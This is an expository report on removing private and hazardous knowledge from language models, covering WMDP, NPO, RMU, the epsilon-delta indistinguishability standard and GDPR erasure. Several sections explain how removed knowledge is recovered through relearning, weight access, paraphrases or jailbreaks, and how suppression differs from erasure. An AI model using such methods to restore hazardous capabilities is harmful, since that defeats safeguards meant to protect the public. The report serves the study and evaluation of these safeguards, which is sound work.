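# Whether indistinguishability is the right goal for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

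## Two reasons for removing knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it lacks some of what it learned. Two reasons for doing this are to protect privacy and to prevent misuse. Suppose a woman discovers that a company trained its language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on web pages that contain her address and an account of her illness. The company deletes the pages from its database when she asks, but the model may still be able to repeat them, so she wants them removed from the model too. Now suppose a developer is about to release a model and finds that it can answer expert questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer wants a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, including someone who works hard to get that help.

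The first reason was privacy. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction for a general machine-learning audience, traces the early research to the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law, which lawmakers wrote without machine learning in mind. Liu also states the usual target: the model should be equivalent to, or at least behave like, a model trained on the same data without the unwanted part. This target makes sense for the woman, because if nobody can tell the two models apart, she is roughly where she would have been if the company had never used her pages. When researchers later turned to dangerous knowledge, they kept the word "unlearning" and often the target too.

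Should both removals be judged by how closely the resulting model resembles one that never learned the content? The obvious alternative is to measure how much data, time and computing power someone would need to recover the content. A model that never learned the content has none to recover, so one might expect the two tests to agree. Whether they do depends on whether one compares the models' internals or only their answers, and on what the person trying to recover the content is able to do.

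Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the field has conflated two problems. They propose "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, such as the woman's pages, and "unlearning" for removing everything that the examples represent, such as a whole area of dangerous biology. Most papers still use "unlearning" for both. Liu divides the motives similarly. Some people want to revoke access to data, as if the developer had borrowed it and now had to return it. Others want to correct a model that learned something undesirable, and Liu suggests that removal can be useful in practice for this purpose without a formal guarantee.

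### What is inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation uses the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which stay fixed once training is over. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Most unlearning methods for language models are a form of fine-tuning.

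A fact such as the woman's address is typically spread over a great many of a model's weights, and each of those weights also plays a part in other things the model can do. So although a company can delete a row from a database in a moment, it has no equivalent operation for a model.

Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for each token and passes it to the next layer. The activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

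### Access through a service and access to the weights

Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests. A user of such a closed model sends and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of the candidate tokens, but never sees the activations. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the company does the training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a safeguard for this arrangement. The company can remove the knowledge after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result. It can also keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and serve the unlearned one to everybody else.

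Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. They can then read its activations, edit individual weights and fine-tune it on any text. No company is there to inspect the training examples or repeat the removal afterwards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. So a removal that withstands questions typed into a website may not withstand someone who has the weights.

### The vocabulary of removal

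Removing knowledge from a language model is like a restaurant giving back a former partner's twelve recipes. Those recipes correspond to the forget set, the examples that represent what the model should lose. The rest of the recipe book corresponds to the retain set, the examples that represent what it should keep. A cook who learned the trade from the same book without those twelve recipes corresponds to the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted content. Some papers call this model the oracle.

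The cook may still make a decent tomato sauce, even if the partner's was among the twelve, because the cook can learn much the same thing from other recipes. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained model can likewise get some examples in the forget set right by generalising from similar examples in its training data. An unlearned model that imitates it faithfully should get them right as well.

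For the developer worried about pathogens, by contrast, the forget set is only a sample of the relevant material. It might hold a few thousand scientific papers on a subject that also appears in many unlisted documents. A model retrained without those papers would probably still learn much of the subject from the other documents. For such cases, Triantafillou and colleagues propose using a model trained without any example of the subject as the comparison, though they concede that it may be impossible in practice to identify those examples.

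Retraining a large model is also very expensive, so for most large models researchers can only reason about what the retrained version would be like. They can avoid this expense by working with invented facts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses TOFU, a test collection of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove some of them. Because these authors appear nowhere in the pretraining data, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining authors gives a retrained model at little cost.

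Relearning is further training that brings removed knowledge back. Someone who studied French for four years at school and then forgot it can often relearn it in a few weeks, while a beginner would need far longer. Similarly, if an unlearned model recovers a subject after much less training than a model that never had it, the unlearned model probably still held some of that knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* calls such knowledge "suppressed" rather than erased, meaning that the model no longer shows it but the weights still hold it.

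Membership inference means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A teacher does something similar when she suspects that a pupil saw an exam paper beforehand because he did far better on it than on other papers of the same difficulty. With a language model, the tester might check whether the model gives a document an unusually high probability compared with similar documents that cannot have been in its training data.

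The examples most exposed to such a test are the ones a model has memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues give a standard measure of memorisation for models that sort examples into classes. It is the chance that a model predicts an example's given label after training on all the data, minus the chance after training on all of it except that example. In their illustration, a model trained on a picture of a cat labelled "chair" can reproduce that label, but a model trained without the picture would never predict it. A private address is somewhat similar, because a model could not infer it from the rest of the training data, whereas a textbook fact about viruses may follow from many other pages.

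### The WMDP benchmark

To check whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from a model, researchers need questions that test for it, but publishing good questions about how to make a weapon is dangerous. Before 2024, governments and AI companies used mostly private tests that covered narrow scenarios, so outside researchers had few ways to evaluate their removal methods. To fill this gap, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cost more than $200,000 to make.

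The questions are a proxy because they cover material that is a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or one component of it. Researchers hope that a model without this material will also lack the hazardous knowledge itself, so that they can test for the material without publishing anything hazardous. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from descriptions of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Experts then removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

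Some older papers give a different number of questions. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, gives 4,157. In April 2024 the project removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse, according to the project's notes as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

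Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, and researchers read a score near 25% as a sign that the model cannot use the knowledge. The evaluation software counts whichever letter (A, B, C or D) the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that produces nonsense when asked an open question gets a score. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They are more willing to draw a conclusion from a low score, which they think makes it likely that the model lacks the knowledge it would need to help.

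The project also supplies text to train on. The forget set for biology is a collection of papers that the question writers drew on. It excludes the questions because a developer wants to use a limited sample to remove knowledge of a whole field, rather than 3,668 particular answers. For the retain set, Li and colleagues collected texts on harmless biology and computing, but they found that removal worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, so they chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. Researchers still use much the same method. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's topic papers as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set. Papers usually also report a score on MMLU, a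 broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to check what else the removal has damaged.

### Three common methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this to make the forget set less probable, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed flipping the sign of the training objective on the text to be forgotten. The procedure has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always go lower and, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the updates to the weights do not shrink once the model has stopped producing the text. If the training goes on too long, the model produces repeated words and gibberish, even on ordinary subjects.

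Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It adapts a technique for making models more agreeable, which trains them on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and uses no preferred ones. It updates the weights as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model forgets. With the method's one tuning parameter set to 1, the factor is 2p/(p + q), where p is the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer and q is the probability that the original model gave it. The factor starts at 1, when p equals q, drops to about 0.18 when p is a tenth of q, and keeps falling towards zero. Researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. When asked about a removed author, a model trained this way tends to reply with a fluent sentence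 that has the right form but the wrong facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on the model's activations. The developer picks one layer and a fixed random direction. Training then penalises the squared distance between the layer's activations on the forget set and a long vector pointing in that direction. On the retain set, it penalises the squared distance from the original model's activations. Training changes the weights of only three layers. The idea is that the later layers cannot do anything sensible when they receive the same large, meaningless vector whenever a hazardous subject comes up. On those subjects, the model produces blank lines, stray fragments or one word over and over, but it writes much as it did before on unrelated ones.

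RMU's training objective does not specify a good answer to a question about the removed subject, which *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) counts as a practical weakness. Gradient ascent and NPO do not specify one either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models are fluent partly because training on the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. Other methods do specify a reply. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) classes them as a separate family, in which the developer trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with an explicit rejection, such as "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues observe that such models tend to profess ignorance on commonsense questions as well. None of these replies quite resembles natural-looking ignorance, the fluent and ordinary response of a model that never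 studied the subject. Depending on the question, that response might be a vague answer, a wrong guess or an admission of not knowing.

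## What indistinguishability means and what it guarantees

Because the weights start as random numbers and the examples arrive in a random order, training the same model twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. Nobody can expect an unlearned model to have exactly the retrained model's weights, since a second retrained model would not have them either. The standard definition therefore compares the probability that unlearning produces a model of a given kind with the probability that retraining does.

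### The definition

Suppose a company runs its unlearning procedure many times with different random choices, and also retrains from scratch many times. Let S be any set of possible models, for example all those that complete the woman's address correctly. The procedure meets the (ε, δ) standard if both of these inequalities hold for every S:

- P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ
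- P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

In the version Triantafillou and colleagues quote, both inequalities must also hold for every training set and every forget set. The upper inequality limits how often unlearned models may do something that retrained models rarely do, such as reciting the address. The lower one sets a minimum for how often they must do something that retrained models often do, such as answering an easy question about the town she lives in.

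The number ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 the factor e^ε is 1, at 0.5 it is about 1.65, and at 3 it is about 20, so something true of 1 in 100 retrained models could be true of 1 in 5 unlearned ones. The number δ (delta) is an extra allowance that matters most for rare events. A procedure that retrains from scratch 99 times out of 100 and otherwise returns the original model unchanged satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Yet if the company handled a thousand requests this way, about ten people's data would not be removed. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that retraining every time gives ε = 0 and δ = 0.

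Researchers took these inequalities from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006 as a way to analyse data about many people without exposing any one of them. Differential privacy compares an analysis that includes a person's record with the same analysis without it. A model trained under that guarantee has in effect already unlearned any single record, so it needs no further changes. But the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, because ε can grow in proportion to the number of records. If each page is one record and ε is 0.1 per record, a forget set of 100 pages gives ε = 10 and a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection. The unlearning definition uses one ε for forget sets of any size, so Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, call it closer to "group privacy" than to single-record privacy.

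### Comparing weights and comparing answers

When S can be any set of weights, the definition gives weight-level indistinguishability. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that one can also measure closeness in behaviour, after fixing which prompts the models receive and how they choose their tokens. This gives output-level indistinguishability. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a practical form of it, in which the tester picks "readout functions" that compute numbers from a model. An adversary might use these numbers to tell the two kinds of model apart.

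Weight-level indistinguishability implies output-level indistinguishability on every prompt, because the weights and the prompt together fix the probability of each answer, but the reverse does not hold. An output-level claim also covers only the prompts that the tester stated, so a comparison of two models on 400 English questions is weak evidence of how they compare in French. Yoon and colleagues list paraphrases, questions in several languages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) among the changes that often bring back supposedly forgotten content.

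### Why indistinguishable weights make a removal durable

Take an attack with a fixed recipe and budget: the attacker fine-tunes the model on certain documents for 50 steps, then sets it a test, and the attack succeeds if the score passes some mark. Assume for now that the recipe leaves nothing to chance. Then each possible set of weights either leads to success or does not. Let S be all the weights that do. S is simply a set of weights, so the definition already covers it:

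P(attack succeeds on an unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(attack succeeds on a retrained model) + δ

If the attack does make random choices, the same inequality holds for each possible set of choices, so it also holds on average. The argument uses no other fact about the attack, so it applies equally to relearning, editing individual weights, reading the activations, or any combination of these. Differential privacy researchers call this property preservation under post-processing, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues also rely on it for unlearning.

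Suppose that ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and that the attack succeeds on 5% of retrained models. Then it can succeed on at most 1.65 × 5% + 1%, or about 9.2%, of unlearned ones. The same reasoning applies whether the attacker has a budget of 10 steps or 10,000. Removal is therefore durable, in that an attacker cannot be much more likely to recover the content from an unlearned model than to teach it to a retrained one in the same time. This protection weakens quickly as ε rises. With the same δ and the same 5%, the limit is about 15% at ε = 1 and 38% at ε = 2, and at ε = 3 it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out.

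The limit is also relative to the retrained model. If that model learns the subject easily, the unlearned one may too, and researchers disagree about which data the retrained model must lack when the subject is dangerous. The derivation assumes that the attacker has only the unlearned model. The inequalities do not cover the extra information available to someone who kept a copy of the original, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used the difference between the two models to infer or reconstruct the deleted examples. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring the sequence of models released over successive deletions to be hard to distinguish from a sequence of retrained ones.

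### Why indistinguishable answers do not

The derivation fails when only the outputs match, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model modifies its weights. Two models that give the same answers can have different weights, so the attack may succeed on only one of them.

Two models can give identical outputs and still differ in how quickly they relearn removed knowledge, as an example with two weights shows. The model multiplies its input by a × b, and the "knowledge" is returning the input unchanged, which requires a × b = 1. Two copies of the model both have a = 0, but b is 5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both return 0 for every input, so no prompt can tell them apart. Standard training on a single example (input 1, correct output 1) moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the squared error, and the distance that a moves is proportional to b. With a step size of 0.04,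 one step takes a to 0.2 in the first copy, which fully restores the knowledge because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The same step takes a to only 0.004 in the second copy, which gives an output of 0.0004, and that copy needs about a hundred steps to come within a tenth of the right answer.

The first copy is an example of suppression because one of its weights still holds most of what the task needs and the other hides it. An experiment with real language models also showed that matching outputs does not guarantee resistance to relearning.

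Output-level indistinguishability still protects against anyone who can only send the stated prompts and read the replies. If those prompts covered everything a user could type, it might be enough for a closed service without fine-tuning, but it would not be enough for an open-weight model.

### The guarantee also limits how robust a removal can be

Suppose a developer has made the content much harder to recover than it would be to teach to a model that never had it, so that an attack with a given budget succeeds on 90% of retrained models but only 10% of unlearned ones. Putting these rates into the definition with δ = 0 gives 0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0.1, so e^ε is at least 9 and ε is at least ln 9, about 2.2. An examiner who ran the attack on a model of unknown origin, and declared it unlearned if the attack failed, would be right 90% of the time.

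A small ε therefore also rules out much extra robustness. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an attack that succeeds on 90% of retrained models fails on the other 10%, so it can fail on at most 1.65 × 10% + 1%, or 17.5%, of unlearned models and must succeed on at least 82.5%. The woman with the address loses nothing by this, but the developer worried about pathogens might well want an unlearned model to be harder to teach than a retrained one.

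### How researchers measure closeness

Checking the definition directly requires many models of each kind. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies, but *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as infeasible for large language models. Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with one or a few retrained models on a chosen feature of their outputs.

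For the fictitious authors of TOFU, that feature is the truth ratio. A question might ask what genre an invented novelist writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and the benchmark supplies a paraphrase of it along with five wrong answers in the same form, such as romance. The truth ratio is:

R = average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

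Here P is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and length is the number of tokens, so the exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower because of their length. The ratio is low when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the true answer because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They use a ratio instead of a plain probability because two models retrained with different seeds can give quite different probabilities to the same answer.

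TOFU then computes R for every question in the forget set, once with each model, and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible value of R, the test finds the fraction of each collection at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two fractions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. TOFU reports this p-value as "forget quality" and counts a value below 0.05 as a detectable difference. In the original experiments, none of the four methods reached 0.05 when removing two authors, even with twice the usual amount of unlearning. Some models reached it on larger forget sets, but they had become unusable.

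A high p-value does not establish that the models are the same. With two authors, there are only 40 questions, so the largest gap between the two collections must reach about 0.3 to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the threshold falls to about 0.1.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measure closeness by membership inference. In one of their tasks the forget set consists of BBC news articles, and a holdout set contains articles from the same collection that the model never saw. They score each text with Min-K% Prob, a test that looks at the tokens the model finds least probable, on the theory that a text the model has trained on contains fewer big surprises. They then compute an AUC, which here is the chance that a random article from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout article. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test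 cannot separate the two sets. The privacy-leakage score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

On the news task, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model had one close to 0, which gives the original a score of −99.8%. A good removal should score between −5% and 5%. A large negative score means the articles are still recognizable as training data, while a large positive score means they are less familiar to the model than articles it has never seen, which also reveals the removal. NPO with ordinary training on the retain set scored 105.8%.

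Of the eight methods in that study, plain gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on PrivLeak for the news task, at 5.2%. But it scored 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep, while the retrained model scored 55, so a model can come close to the retrained one on PrivLeak and still differ greatly from it in other ways. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.8% on the same task, using a method that edits the model without fine-tuning. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a good deal with the sample of texts, so small differences in PrivLeak may mean little.

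Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models with the TOFU facts and 30 without, and checked how well each measure separated the two groups. Truth ratio scored highest of the twelve, at 0.95 out of 1, and Min-K% Prob scored 0.93. They then took unlearned models that had passed a measure and trained them again on the forget set. A measure got full marks if the unlearned models' scores moved back no faster than a retrained model's did. Truth ratio scored 0.43 and Min-K% Prob 0.57. Min-K% Prob scored only 0.48 when they stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way of saving memory that teaches the model nothing. These measures are good at detecting whether a model currently shows the knowledge, but much worse at predicting what it will show after someone changes the weights.

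A more demanding output-level measure is FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), from Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. It has no fixed list of right and wrong answers. Each model writes its own answers to a question, 100 of them in the experiments, and both models then compute the probability of each answer:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained ÷ p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned ÷ p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

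The score is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Two models retrained with different seeds do not score exactly zero, so Cho and colleagues compared retrained models with one another and used the resulting score as the realistic target.

None of the five methods tested on TOFU reached indistinguishability. DPO (which here trains the model to prefer refusals) and NPO often levelled off far from the target, while gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set moved further away the longer they ran. A newer method, inverted hinge loss, achieved nearly perfect forget quality when it removed 10% of the authors. But when asked what one author's father did for a living, a model unlearned with this method just repeated the word "the". Retrained models guessed an occupation instead. One gave "a professional videographer" a probability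 of about 30%, and two others, trained with different seeds, gave it about 6% and 0.2%. A model unlearned with NPO gave it about one chance in 80 billion.

This is strong evidence that a good forget-quality score can hide a large difference in behaviour. One of the paper's other examples is weaker evidence. After gradient ascent on two authors, the model still recited their details word for word, although its forget quality had risen from −20.73 to −5.03. The score there is the logarithm of a p-value, so −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still below TOFU's own threshold for passing. The example is more useful for showing how much the score depends on the choice of answers, because the score fell to −31.05 when Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original wording. FADE avoids that choice, but it still depends on the questions, and a low FADE score would not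 show that a removal could withstand relearning.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a membership test that targets especially vulnerable examples one at a time. Against one method based on gradient ascent, the test identified up to 54% of the short word sequences it targeted, while wrongly flagging only 1% of those that had never been in the training data. They found tests on randomly chosen examples substantially understated such leakage.

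Researchers can also estimate a lower bound on ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained small models, unlearned different batches of examples each time, and had an auditor guess from the final model which batches had been in the forget set. The better the guesses, the larger ε must be. On an image classifier, gradient ascent on the forget set followed by fine-tuning on the rest had an ε of at least about 80, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. On a small model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare, the estimated lower bound for the same method was only 0.17. This kind of audit can refute a claim of indistinguishability but cannot confirm one, because a low estimate may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. For one method with a formal guarantee, the estimate stayed near zero even when the researchers set the permitted ε to 100,000.

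### What one model's weights can prove

A regulator who receives a single model and a promise that the company has removed the woman's pages is in an even harder position. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the weights cannot show whether the company kept its promise. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 average to the same number as 3 and 3. A company could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contained the woman's pages with a batch that doesn't contain them but gives almost exactly the same change. The edited log leads to the same final weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show in experiments that it is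 feasible for standard models and datasets.

If training with her pages and training without them can produce the same weights, neither the weights nor the log proves which happened. The company could leave the model unchanged and still claim to have unlearned the pages. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the model, and that an auditor has to verify that procedure, perhaps with cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a particular program. This fits the (ε, δ) definition, which compares two procedures rather than individual models.

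Their argument establishes only what is possible, however, not how likely it is. If a model recites an unlisted address and a private medical history, it is very unlikely to have come from an honest training run that excluded the pages containing them. Weights and outputs can therefore be good evidence that a company used someone's data or that a removal failed, but they are much weaker evidence that a removal succeeded.

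### Certificates for large language models

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a procedure meets the definition for stated values of ε and δ. Most existing proofs require a convex loss, which roughly means that training ends near the same place wherever it starts. Neural networks don't train that way, so these proofs don't apply to them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a method that has a proof for convex losses on a neural network that classifies images. They found that its ε was at least 142.5, worse than for any of the methods they audited that had no proof.

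A few certificates do cover neural networks. One method, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, repeatedly adds random noise to the weights, keeping them within a fixed distance of zero, until nearly all trace of their starting values is gone. It then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. The noise also destroys useful knowledge, which is difficult to avoid. The proof applies equally to any starting weights, including completely random ones. So if the method could guarantee a good model in fewer steps than retraining takes, running it from random weights would produce an equally good model and would itself be a faster way to retrain. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses this contradiction to show that such a worst-case certificate cannot guarantee both good performance and a saving over retraining. The paper suggests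 that the guarantee is stronger than necessary, since real unlearning starts from a trained model.

The methods developers use on language models have no such proofs. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most of them are "local" methods that work mainly from the forget set, while certified methods typically need more information or place conditions on the original training. The result of a local method also depends on the path training took before unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that the existing guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models".

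No one appears to have published an (ε, δ) certificate for unlearning in a large language model, apart from the trivial one that comes with retraining. Splitting the training data into separate parts and training a model on each would make retraining cheaper, because the developer would have to retrain only the models whose data included the deleted pages. Thudi and colleagues note that even this may cost too much. For now, a developer who needs the guarantee has to retrain without the data or leave it out of pretraining in the first place.

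## Why privacy and data-protection law favour indistinguishability

### How a trace can harm someone

A model can reveal something about a person without repeating any of her data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on the notes of its HIV patients, and an employer wonders whether a job applicant is one of them. The employer knows her name, her date of birth and the date of a hospital visit, and can guess how a doctor would have written them in her notes. If the model gives the guessed text a much higher probability than similar text about invented people, her notes were probably in the training data. Since all the notes came from HIV patients, the employer can infer that she probably has HIV.

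Now suppose she asks the hospital to delete her notes, and it uses an unlearning method that makes them as improbable as possible. The employer repeats the test and finds that the model gives lines about her a far lower probability than lines about invented people. This suggests that the hospital had notes about her and deleted them, so the employer reaches the same conclusion as before.

A model retrained without her notes would treat her like anyone else the hospital had never seen. If the unlearned model is indistinguishable from that one, the employer's test gives about the same result whether or not she was a patient. Under the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0, the result can multiply the employer's odds that she was a patient by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, an employer who initially put the probability at 10% could raise it to at most about 15%. A trace of removal therefore harms privacy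 even when nobody can recover the text, because it is evidence that she was a patient.

This goal can conflict with the goal of making a model as ignorant as possible. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tuned unlearning methods for image classifiers in two ways. For privacy, they tried to make the model's loss (a measure of its error) the same on forgotten images as on unseen images of the same classes, so that a membership test would do no better than chance. For removing bias, they tried to make the model misclassify as many of the forgotten images as possible. A model that succeeds at the second goal will often fail at the first, because images it nearly always gets wrong are easy to pick out. NPO failed in this way on the BBC articles, with a privacy-leakage score of 105.8%.

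### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the right to erasure. A person can require a company to erase personal data about her "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, she may have withdrawn her consent, the company may no longer need the data, or it may have used them unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research. A company that has made the data public must also take "reasonable steps" to tell others who process them that she wants links and copies erased. Article 17 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) does not mention trained models, retraining or indistinguishability.

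Companies struggle to comply with the right to be forgotten even where no AI is involved. Regulators issue a penalty over this right about once every nine days, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026).

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators coordinate how they apply the GDPR, whether an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data. The Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case, since personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. They should accept a model as anonymous only if two risks are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone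 extracts that person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", and that likelihood depends on cost, time, available technology and any extra information an attacker might have. They may therefore expect more resistance to extraction from a model that anyone can download than from one that only a company's employees can use. This part of the test concerns how hard it is to extract data, so it partly resembles the standard that biosecurity motivates.

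However, the test also covers inference. The Board gives membership inference as an example of what someone might infer from a model in realistic scenarios, and lists it among the attacks a company could test against. If a model reveals that a person's notes were in a collection about HIV patients, it reveals information about her, so it would be hard to call the model anonymous. Matching a retrained model would help a company with this part of the test, at least for the person whose data it removed, but the Board does not ask for this comparison.

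The Opinion treats unlearning as an optional safeguard. A company can train on personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override, and the Board suggests measures that might help the company meet this test. The company could let people report that a model reproduces their data, and then assess whether unlearning techniques would fix the problem. It could also use techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", wording that covers suppression as well as removal. If the company broke the law when it trained the model, a regulator can order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even the model. The regulator may consider whether retraining would be enough when deciding if such an order is proportionate.

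Researchers set the standard that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one; neither Article 17 nor the Opinion requires it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that unlearning papers often interpret Article 17 as applying to trained models, but that lawyers and researchers still disagree about whether and how it does. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for indistinguishability from retraining. They mention the right to be forgotten as a reason for removing data, but take their definition from earlier machine-learning papers.

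European courts have sometimes accepted what this report calls suppression, which falls far short of indistinguishability. In 2019, as Bogen and colleagues recount, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing certain links in its search results for EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), one proposed article would explicitly allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, which many already do on disputed legal grounds. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize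 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*; The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. If the training rule passes, a person whose data a company used on the basis of legitimate interest would have no consent to withdraw, so she would need another ground for erasure, such as an objection to the processing.

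### Two formal accounts of deletion

Since the law leaves "erasure" so open, cryptographers have proposed precise definitions. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) compares a real world, in which a person gives data to a company and later has them deleted, with an ideal world, in which she never contacts the company. Under its definition, the company's memory after the deletion and everything that has passed between the company and third parties must, taken together, have the same or nearly the same probability distribution in both worlds.

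Garg and colleagues call this approach "leave no trace", and it is easy to violate by accident. If a company stores files side by side and erases one, the gap may reveal how big the file was and whose it was. The definition also forbids a company from sharing a person's data with anyone else, even before she asks for deletion, because the company could not then restore things to how they would have been if it had never held the data.

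This definition is stricter than the GDPR as Garg and colleagues read it, because a company must erase whatever it derived from the data and not only the data. They also point out that under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, which might suggest that a company can keep the results. They find this unsatisfactory because a trained model can memorise the data that the person wanted gone. They offer their definition as something the law could reasonably expect, or could explicitly require in future, but they do not claim that the law requires it now.

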